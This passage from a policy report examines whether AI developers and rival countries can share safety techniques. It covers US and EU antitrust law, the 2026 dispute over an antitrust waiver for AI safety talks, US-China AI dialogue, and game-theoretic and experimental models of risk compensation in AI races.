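Confidential exchanges involve an agreement, so their content matters more. A law-firm overview on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, compares reports of AI vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents to the information that cybersecurity companies already share. Warnings about distillation are harder to classify because they may reveal who a company's customers are and how they use its models. In April 2026, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief declined to specifically discuss American developers' cooperation against distillation but said his team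 monitored this area, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Privately sharing a training method is probably lawful in most cases too, but it might reveal more about a future product than a list of jailbreaks would.

Using a shared test is fairly safe under competition law if each developer decides what to do with its own results. But if several companies adopt the same test of bioweapons knowledge and also agree not to release any model that scores above 50%, they have agreed to limit supply as well as to measure risk.

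Felstead examines a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers pause work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous abilities. He considers four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little concern because there is no agreement.
- The developers sign a contract to pause together. This carries considerable risk, since a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output.
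- Each developer signs a separate agreement with the same outside auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed. One company's failure would still stop another's work, but Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.
- A law or regulation requires the pause. Obeying it would not violate antitrust law.

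For the third version, Felstead draws an analogy with college sports. The Supreme Court has accepted that teams must agree on some rules, because otherwise there would be no games to sell. The comparison fits AI poorly, since companies can sell chatbots without agreeing on when to pause.

### Existing US tools

In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical cybersecurity information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They did not extend this reassurance to exchanges of information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. A jailbreak and its fix resemble the technical information they described, but a model's release date does not.

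Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat information for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers some research sharing between AI developers. But the Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but in November the Senate had not begun debating its own version. The 2014 statement predates the Act and doesn't depend on it.

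Companies with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, which explains how the department views the plan under antitrust law. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Either could suit a narrow project, such as testing one another's unreleased models. But preparing a request takes work, and a favourable reply doesn't prevent a private lawsuit. Courts may find official guidance persuasive but don't have to follow it.

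The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more protection in court. It requires judges to assess qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits successful plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. If a court found that a research project had cost customers $100 million, the companies would owe $100 million under the Act and $300 million without it. The Act covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information, and it also extends the rule of reason to organisations that develop technical standards. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a joint pause.

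Felstead's 2025 paper argues that developers may avoid useful cooperation because they fear an investigation, even if they would eventually win. His 2026 article sets out four remedies:

- amend the research act to allow limits on output that respond to specific dangers, under a transparent, time-limited process open to review
- create an exemption for sharing AI safety information, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law
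- restore official guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with explicit protection for safety research
- encourage developers to request business-review letters

Only the first proposal would permit something that existing law might forbid outright. The others would mainly reassure developers about cooperation that is probably already legal. Some developers may need that reassurance, since members of the Frontier Model Forum spent a year working out their agreement with lawyers. Felstead also suggests that fear of antitrust law may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. Neither company has given this reason, and both had obvious commercial reasons not to show a competitor an unreleased model.

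European Union law also allows some joint research. According to a 2023 EU regulation that Felstead quotes, cooperation is most likely to bring progress when companies contribute complementary skills or assets. But European regulators can bring a case without proving a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that in cases about pricing software, the European Commission considers coordinated behaviour or an exchange of information sufficient. Developers sharing safety information in Europe would therefore be wise to keep prices and release plans out of the exchange.

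### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He wrote that the government should help developers discuss this, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman replied the same day that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

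Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google, which had begun several weeks earlier, did not need a waiver. He compared the talks to airlines helping one another with safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was hostile to the request. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he told an audience at Georgetown University on 15 September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He said this was his personal opinion and that President Trump would set the government's AI policy. Mondaq quotes him as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies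 were trying to keep new competitors out.

The Justice Department was more welcoming. On 17 September, Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust division, said any leading AI developer that wanted to discuss a concern "would get a meeting". He added that no company had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He also said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI.

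The next day, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming the companies had illegally agreed to slow development. Their complaint relies heavily on Amodei's essay and on the public replies of Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The plaintiffs say the companies may not agree to slow down together, but they don't object to a company doing so on its own, as Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* explains.

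The plaintiffs may struggle to show that public expressions of support amount to an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat unspoken coordination between rivals as a violation of Section 1. Still, an informal government waiver wouldn't necessarily have stopped these customers from suing. Full protection would require a law, because an agency can't create a new exemption by itself.

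Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This sounds more ambitious than Amodei's narrow waiver. A bill by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff is closer to his original wording. It would let developers share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data from their models. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the proposal had become part of a defence bill, though Bloomberg thought any AI proposal was unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

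Neither the Justice Department nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) appears to have issued antitrust guidance on AI safety by early December 2026. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, over FTC Commissioner Andrew Ferguson's dissent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that both agencies were working on an update. In November, most of the experts in the Chamber's survey opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance. The Justice Department released AI guidance on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' internal controls.

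Amodei and OpenAI may both have been right, because they seem to have had different activities in mind. Existing law allows competitors to discuss attacks and testing methods, as Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also argued. An agreement on the pace of development carries much more legal risk, and an exemption could make a real difference there. Developers that want to share techniques have little need to wait for the debate over an exemption to end.

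### Could safety standards entrench the largest developers?

Critics of the waiver worry that large developers will use safety to protect themselves from competition. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few companies with shared commercial interests write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request "a ruse" and proposes structured safety talks instead. One of the Chamber's experts said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

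The objection applies even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the largest developers sincerely agree on a standard that every advanced model needs an outside audit and a trial with human participants, which would together cost each developer $30 million a year. A company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on this, while one with $60 million would spend half. If customers or regulators then insist on the standard, the smaller company may have to leave the market, even if its model is no more dangerous.

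Supporters of sharing can reply that publishing a technique has the opposite effect. In the earlier invented example, publication cut a rival's cost of using a safety method from $54 million to $34 million. If the inventor shared the method only within a closed club, members would pay $34 million and outsiders would still pay $54 million. The outsiders' costs wouldn't have risen, but they would be $20 million higher than the members'. If the club then persuaded regulators to make the method compulsory, outsiders that hadn't been using it would have to pay the full $54 million.

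Publishing the standard would only partly answer the objection, because a small developer would still have to pay for the audit and the human trial. It would be better protected if it could also vote on the standard and the most expensive requirements applied only to models with dangerous abilities. The Mondaq overview similarly advises companies to set fair rules for participation and to check whether their collaboration would exclude competitors.

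Existing antitrust law gives developers some protection by letting them sue if a standards body unfairly shuts them out. A broad exemption could remove that protection, while one limited to technical threat information would leave most of it in place.

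## Can safety techniques be shared between rival countries?

A government that helps a rival country make its AI safer may also make that country stronger. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, and in at least one case it decided to help.

Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. The US kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, and officials worried that someone there might use one without the president's approval. Once the weapons had locks, allied troops could still train with them, but the US controlled the code needed to use them.

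The US also gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of the locks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) draws on political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) to explain why this was possible. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing an accident from escalating into war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

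Many other technologies are not simple enough to share. An engineer can describe a basic combination lock without describing the weapon it protects. But if the lock is deep inside the warhead and works with its firing system, a useful explanation of the lock may also reveal how the warhead works.

Some AI safety techniques are also easier to share than others. Anyone can explain constitutional AI in a few pages without discussing a particular model. Helping a rival install a probe that reads a model's internal workings could require much closer contact, and each side might learn secrets about the other's models. Sharing RLHF also presents a problem that sharing the locks did not, because RLHF makes a model more useful, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more destructive.

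### Which safety work is least risky to share?

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance the most capable AI systems in general, or it could help the rival catch up. It could expose secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks. It could also give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both countries use.

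They rate these risks for four areas of research:

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
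| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for what to do when a model passes a danger threshold. They score best because countries only write down what they already know and don't need access to each other's systems. Countries can still try to write standards that favour their own companies, but Bucknall and colleagues think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

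Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Checking a system doesn't improve it, and the countries can agree in advance on what inspectors may see. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly unarmed planes over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors that showed a set level of detail. Inspectors checking AI systems could still learn too much, for instance by noticing a data centre's security systems. A country that helped design the checks could also hide a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying people to find such flaws.

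Evaluations are riskier to share because a good test of a dangerous ability has to get a model to perform at its best, and the methods for this can also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now put this in their models' standing instructions. Tests for weapons knowledge may also contain sensitive information, and they give anyone trying to build a dangerous model a score to aim for. Tests for bias or false statements avoid most of these problems.

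Shared infrastructure includes chips and research software. A rival could use chips meant for safety experiments to train a dangerous model, though its partners might notice if the chips were in a shared data centre. Testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, is much less likely to reveal secrets.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they cover only risks. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left the benefits of each area for later work. Roughly speaking, the areas rated less risky seem to do less to lower alignment costs. A shared definition of an incident does little to make a safe model cheaper to build, while a good set of tests could save a developer months. Testing software may be the best compromise, because it saves real work and reveals little.

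The ratings also leave out methods for training a model to behave well, which are central to the case for sharing. Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as an example of safety work that also improves performance, but they don't rate it. By their criteria, it would probably score worse than evaluations on both capability-related risks.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A country leading in AI could also ask for something in return for its help. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, uses a mathematical model to study one such bargain. The leading country shares some of its discoveries, and the country behind it gives up trying to build the most powerful kind of AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power safely and checks that they aren't using it to build weapons.

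In the model, two countries are racing towards a breakthrough called transformative AI, and neither knows how many discoveries it will take. In each round, both countries decide whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both. The leading country then decides how much of its knowledge to share.

Each discovery has a value, α, in every round. If both countries have the discovery, they split its value. If only the leader has it, the leader gets all of it. When the two countries have *n* discoveries in common and the leader has *G* more, the leader receives

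*n* × α/2 + *G* × α

in each round, and the laggard receives *n* × α/2.

Suppose α is 0.9, the leader has five discoveries and the laggard has three. The leader receives 3.15 a round and the laggard 1.35. If the leader shares one discovery, it receives 2.7 in every later round, 0.45 less than before, and the laggard receives 1.8.

Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between the countries stays the same. It shares nothing after the final breakthrough. In return, the laggard stops its own research. The leader can then be sure of reaching transformative AI first, and there are fewer accidents because only one country is doing research. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested discoveries without paying to make them. If either country breaks the agreement, both go back to what they would have done without it, which is usually to race.

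### When the pact holds

The pact holds only if both countries prefer it to a race, which depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. Stafford and Trager give an example in which α is 0.9, research costs 1 a round, winning the race is worth 1 a round and losing it costs 4. In this example, the pact works only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries.

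Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable, discoveries come often, any single discovery is unlikely to be the final breakthrough, and a great deal depends on who makes that breakthrough first. High stakes are needed because a leader with little to lose has no reason to give anything up for the laggard's restraint. This is surprising, since higher stakes might seem to make cooperation harder. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader refused the pact at every gap between the two.

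When ordinary advances are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind may stop competing even if the leader shares nothing. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader may also be willing to share with a distant laggard just to keep it from causing them. When ordinary advances are too valuable, no pact holds, regardless of the gap between leader and laggard.

Paying the laggard to stop its research can be less reliable than sharing discoveries. The leader would keep moving ahead, and could stop paying once the laggard was no longer a threat. A laggard that expects this will refuse the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race if the leader breaks its promise. Stafford and Trager don't show that sharing is always the better offer, because payment works better under some other assumptions.

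They also tested pacts in which one country can cheat in secret. A pact can survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, especially when transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely. It can also survive if the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, provided the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. This second kind of pact can fail through bad luck, because a leader that has lost its lead has nothing new to share, and the laggard can't tell this apart from cheating.

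Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. But alliances also gave many countries a reason not to build them, and some studies have found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. A historian cited in the paper doubts that the US saw the treaty as a trade.

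### Why a pact is different from publication

Under this kind of pact, the leader can obtain restraint only because it can stop sharing if the laggard starts racing again. Once a developer publishes a safety technique, a rival country can use it whether or not the country shows restraint, so the developer can no longer bargain with the technique.

Offering a safety technique might not persuade a rival to hold back much, even if the technique were secret. The laggard in the model gives up its research because it receives discoveries that make it richer or more powerful. A filter that blocks dangerous answers would add much less wealth or power. The leader would probably have to share advances in capability too, which critics of publishing RLHF wanted to avoid.

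Stafford and Trager include safe ways of operating AI among the things the leading country could share, but they don't model how much either country spends on safety. They suggest a pact would reduce the pressure to cut corners, which is plausible because the leading country would no longer be racing. Their model therefore gives more direct support to a pact that slows competition than to sharing safety techniques.

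### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, they agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement limits how the two countries use AI, but it doesn't provide either country with a safety technique.

The United States and China returned to the subject in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that negotiators discussed AI during trade talks. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, where the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, the White House said the purpose of the dialogue was to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

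The White House called the US-China dialogue on AI the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept referring to artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting would take place by November.

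None of these accounts mentions an exchange of safety techniques, and the governments seem to have intended something narrower. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts told VOA that they expected the countries to notify each other of incidents but not to cooperate on technology. Trump has also made clear that he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China.

The governments gave few details even about the incident channel when they announced it. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reported that the channel had no start date and that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each country would disclose. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Another expert gave the example of an accidental AI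 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

A warning about a fault in one country's AI system could help developers in a rival country look for the same fault in their own systems. It would save them less work than a tested fix, but it would also reveal less about the system that failed.

The size of the American lead may be an obstacle to anything more ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard in that position may refuse to stop racing. Real countries don't follow the model exactly, but neither government's description of the September agreement includes a promise by China to give up any line of AI research.

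### Research that already crosses borders

Published safety techniques already reach China without an agreement between governments. DeepSeek, for example, used a method from Anthropic's constitutional AI paper. To keep a technique from a rival, a government would have to stop its companies from publishing it, which would also keep it from allies and smaller developers at home.

American and Chinese researchers also work together directly, and Bucknall and colleagues report that they collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. Most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-authors. Among those that do, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors, and it still held that position in the latest complete figures.

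Reading a paper is easier than arranging joint research. Universities may have to check whether a foreign partner has military links or is on a sanctions list, and whether export controls cover the work. A Chinese developer can download an American paper without a partner, so worsening relations between the two countries would probably disrupt joint projects before the spread of published techniques.

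An agreement between the two governments would therefore be most useful for safety work that developers don't publish, such as working attacks on their models and complete tests for weapons knowledge. Both governments would have strong reasons to keep those attacks and tests secret.

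## If safety becomes cheaper for everyone, does competition become safer?

If a safety technique reaches every developer, each can make its systems safe for less. A developer that puts some of the savings into getting ahead of its rivals is showing a form of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard has made each risky act less dangerous or less costly. For example, drivers with better brakes may drive faster and lose some of the safety the brakes gave them.

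Researchers have built several mathematical models of races to develop AI, but we can only infer what most of them imply about sharing safety techniques. It therefore helps to start with an example made for this question.

### A worked example

In this invented example, two developers each have a budget of 1. A developer spends *x* on safety and 1 − *x* on speed, and its chance of winning the race is its share of the total speed. If its rival spends *y* on safety, that chance is

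(1 − *x*) / (2 − *x* − *y*).

The winner's system is safe with probability

1 − exp(−*x*/*c*),

where *c* is the cost of safety. A developer gains only if it wins with a safe system, so it chooses the *x* that makes the product of these two probabilities as large as possible. At that point, a little more safety spending would reduce its chance of winning by the same proportion as it raised its chance of being safe:

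1/(1 − *x*) − 1/(2 − *x* − *y*) = 1 / (*c*(exp(*x*/*c*) − 1)).

The developers are identical, so each spends the same amount. Setting *y* equal to *x* gives

*c*(exp(*x*/*c*) − 1) = 2(1 − *x*).

When *c* is 0.5, each developer spends 0.53 on safety, and the chance of a safe outcome is 65%. Then someone publishes a technique that halves *c* to 0.25. Each developer cuts its safety spending to 0.43, but the chance of a safe outcome still rises to 82%. If both had kept spending 0.53, it would have reached 88%, so risk compensation removes about a quarter of the possible gain.

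Now suppose one rival spends nothing on safety and ignores the new technique. Its system is never safe, so the outcome is safe only if the careful developer wins and its own system is safe. With *y* at zero, the careful developer's best choice satisfies

*c*(exp(*x*/*c*) − 1) = (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*).

| | Cost of safety 0.5 | Cost of safety 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both developers take care** | | |
| Safety spending by each | 0.53 | 0.43 |
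| Chance of a safe outcome | 65% | 82% |
| **One rival ignores safety** | | |
| Careful developer's safety spending | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Careful developer's chance of winning | 34% | 38% |
| Chance of a safe outcome | 21% | 30% |

Halving the cost of safety helps much less when the rival ignores safety. If the rival instead started taking care at the old cost, the chance of a safe outcome would rise from 21% to 65%. In this example, a cheaper technique is most valuable if it leads a reckless developer to use it.

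### When faster progress makes safety harder

The example assumes that a given amount of safety spending works equally well at any speed of development. But faster progress may produce more powerful systems that are harder to secure. After the technique halves the cost of safety, each developer's speed rises from 0.47 to 0.57, about 21%. Suppose the cost of safety also rises with the cube of speed, but the developers don't notice and still spend 0.43 on safety. The chance of a safe outcome is then only 62%, lower than before anyone published the technique. If developers don't notice the rise in cost, publishing the technique lowers the chance of a safe outcome whenever the cost rises faster than roughly the 2.5th power of speed.

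Developers that foresaw the extra difficulty would cut their safety spending less. In this example, they could not end up less safe than before, because moving money from safety to speed would be worthwhile only if their systems had become safer. The reversal therefore depends on developers underestimating how much harder safety becomes.

Jensen and colleagues found that a reversal can also happen when developers make no such mistake, if the cheaper input helps them improve performance as well as safety. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between the two. Its performance is

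*p* = *B* × *Xₚ*^β,

where *Xₚ* is the computing power it spends on performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

*s* = *A* × *Xₛ*^α × *p*^(−θ),

where *Xₛ* is the computing power it spends on safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of spending are, and α and β measure how quickly the returns grow as spending rises. The last number, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing raises safety only if θ is smaller than α/β.

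For example, let α and β both be 0.5, and suppose a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster (odds of 4 to 1). It then doubles its computing power for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its chance rises to 83%. If θ is 2, its chance falls to 74%, because the improvement in performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, which gives strong evidence of how it behaves but not a general proof.

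A shared technique that helps only with safety is more like an increase in *A*, and Jensen and colleagues make no claim about an increase in *A* for every developer. Their result is more relevant to techniques like RLHF that also improve the product, because the gain in performance could outweigh the gain in safety. They leave the sharing of productivity-enhancing insights to future research.

Their results on subsidies also suggest an argument for secrecy, since keeping a useful technique private gives a developer an advantage much like a private discount on computing. In one comparison, one developer was twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and a subsidy halved the recipient's computing price. When safety became moderately harder to achieve as performance improved, subsidising only the stronger developer gave the safest result. Helping the weaker one would have narrowed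 the gap and put more pressure on the leader to cut corners on safety. This argument also applies mainly to techniques that improve performance. Even then, a small subsidy for one developer could make the outcome less safe.

### What a lead is worth

The link between a leader's advantage and its caution comes from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

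The teams also differ from those in the worked example in that they may care who wins. Their enmity, *e*, is 0 if they would be just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win themselves. It is 1 if they think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when

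*s* = Δ/*e*.

If the leader chose any higher level of safety, the runner-up would cut corners to overtake it. A leader with a small advantage therefore has to be less careful, unless that advantage is at least *e*, in which case the leader can be completely safe.

With *n* teams whose capabilities are random, the average risk of disaster is

1 − μ / (*e*(*n* + 1))

when μ is no larger than *e*. If μ is larger, the risk has an additional term,

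(μ − *e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*),

because safety can't rise above 1. When μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, since more teams usually means a smaller lead.

The model doesn't include sharing techniques, but it is easy to add their effect by reducing how much safety slows a team down. Halving the speed lost per unit of safety has the same effect as doubling μ. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can now be 60% safe instead of 30%. It gives up as much speed as before, so there is no risk compensation until it reaches full safety. The average risk with two teams falls from 67% to 42%.

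The risk depends only on the ratio of μ to *e*, so halving enmity would work just as well. Bova and colleagues examine reducing enmity by having developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If every developer pledged half of these profits to causes that all of them valued as highly as their own profits, enmity would halve.

*Racing to the Precipice* also finds that teams can create more danger when they know more about each other. Shared safety tests could therefore increase the danger, because the results may show how far ahead a developer is. But the teams in the paper's model choose only once. When developers can respond to one another over time, better information may help them slow down.

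### Waiting for safety to catch up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop their capabilities at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change speed at any time. Safety research raises a threshold at a constant speed, *g*. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. If either firm's capability exceeds it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

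Both firms in the model have the same safety threshold, much as they would if all safety research were published. But neither firm pays for the research or decides whether to share it, so any conclusion about sharing has to be inferred from the model.

In the simplest version, disasters strike above the threshold at a constant rate, λ. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can instead keep level with safety. Between these values, either pattern is possible. The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.6.

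| Speed of safety research (*g*) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Race |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Keep level with safety |

Faster safety research makes the firms more willing to wait, because they give up less growth by waiting. This is the opposite of risk compensation. But faster research may not be enough by itself to prevent racing. When the danger grows gradually as a firm moves further above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms do.

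A technique that makes it less dangerous to go above the threshold can have a much worse effect. With *g* at 0.5 and λ at 1.2, the firms can keep level with safety and face no risk. If a new safeguard makes each moment above the threshold less dangerous, cutting λ by two-thirds to 0.4, both firms race above the threshold and face some risk.

The effect of sharing a technique may therefore depend on what the technique does. A method for aligning more capable models is like a faster-rising threshold, while a safeguard that limits the damage after a model misbehaves is more like a reduction in λ. Many real techniques probably do some of both, so their effect on the race would be hard to predict.

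Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. A firm that can develop a model privately for a long time before release can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Their *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that each decide when to stop developing for good. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, neither may ever stop. If each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, they race until disaster. The paper's model doesn't include safety research, so it is more relevant to sharing test results about unreleased AI models than to making safety cheaper.

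### Estimating risk compensation

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, contains the closest match to a technique that every developer can use. In the paper, three companies race from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. At first, each uses half of its computing power to research more capable AI and 5% to research safety. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario, so it is an assumption, not an estimate of the real risk.

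Gan then makes each month of safety research more productive for all three companies. This directly tests the effect of making safety easier to achieve, though the model doesn't include the decision to publish.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies keep the same speed | Computing used for capability research | Risk after they change speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 50% | 75% |
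| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% | 44% |

By racing faster, the companies undo between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. This is close to the quarter in the worked example, but the similarity is partly luck because the two models make different assumptions. In the last row, the companies have reached the highest research share the model allows, so they might have undone more without that limit.

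Some of the increase in speed is reasonable, because companies have less need to wait when safety research works better. If a common rule set all three companies' research to maximise their joint profits, they would also speed up after a 25% improvement. But their risk would fall from 5.8% to 4.9%, while the racing companies' risk would still be 66%. In this model, better safety techniques reduce the danger of the race, but by much less than an enforceable limit on speed would.

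Gan also considers a case in which every company immediately publishes all its discoveries about making AI more capable. No company could then get ahead, so none would gain by racing, and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. This complicates the worry that shared safety work speeds up rivals. But the result requires complete and immediate publication, and real companies keep some research private. Publishing an occasional safety technique that also improves performance would help rivals but wouldn't stop the race.

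### An experiment with people

Race models assume that developers calculate their best choices, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online to play rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately:

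| Player's choice | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from then on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player that had gone furthest won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk, set by the researchers, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

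Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%, in which people seem to have chosen Unsafe more often than in the other two. (One figure caption states the reverse, but the other statistics and the discussion support this reading.) The difference was small to moderate, and it fits the idea that people take more risks when a safeguard makes those risks less dangerous.

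The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor of people's choices. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the main analysis, the link was statistically significant in only one version, and only for rounds after both players had chosen Safe. The researchers had not preplanned these analyses, and they warn that the results don't establish cause and effect.

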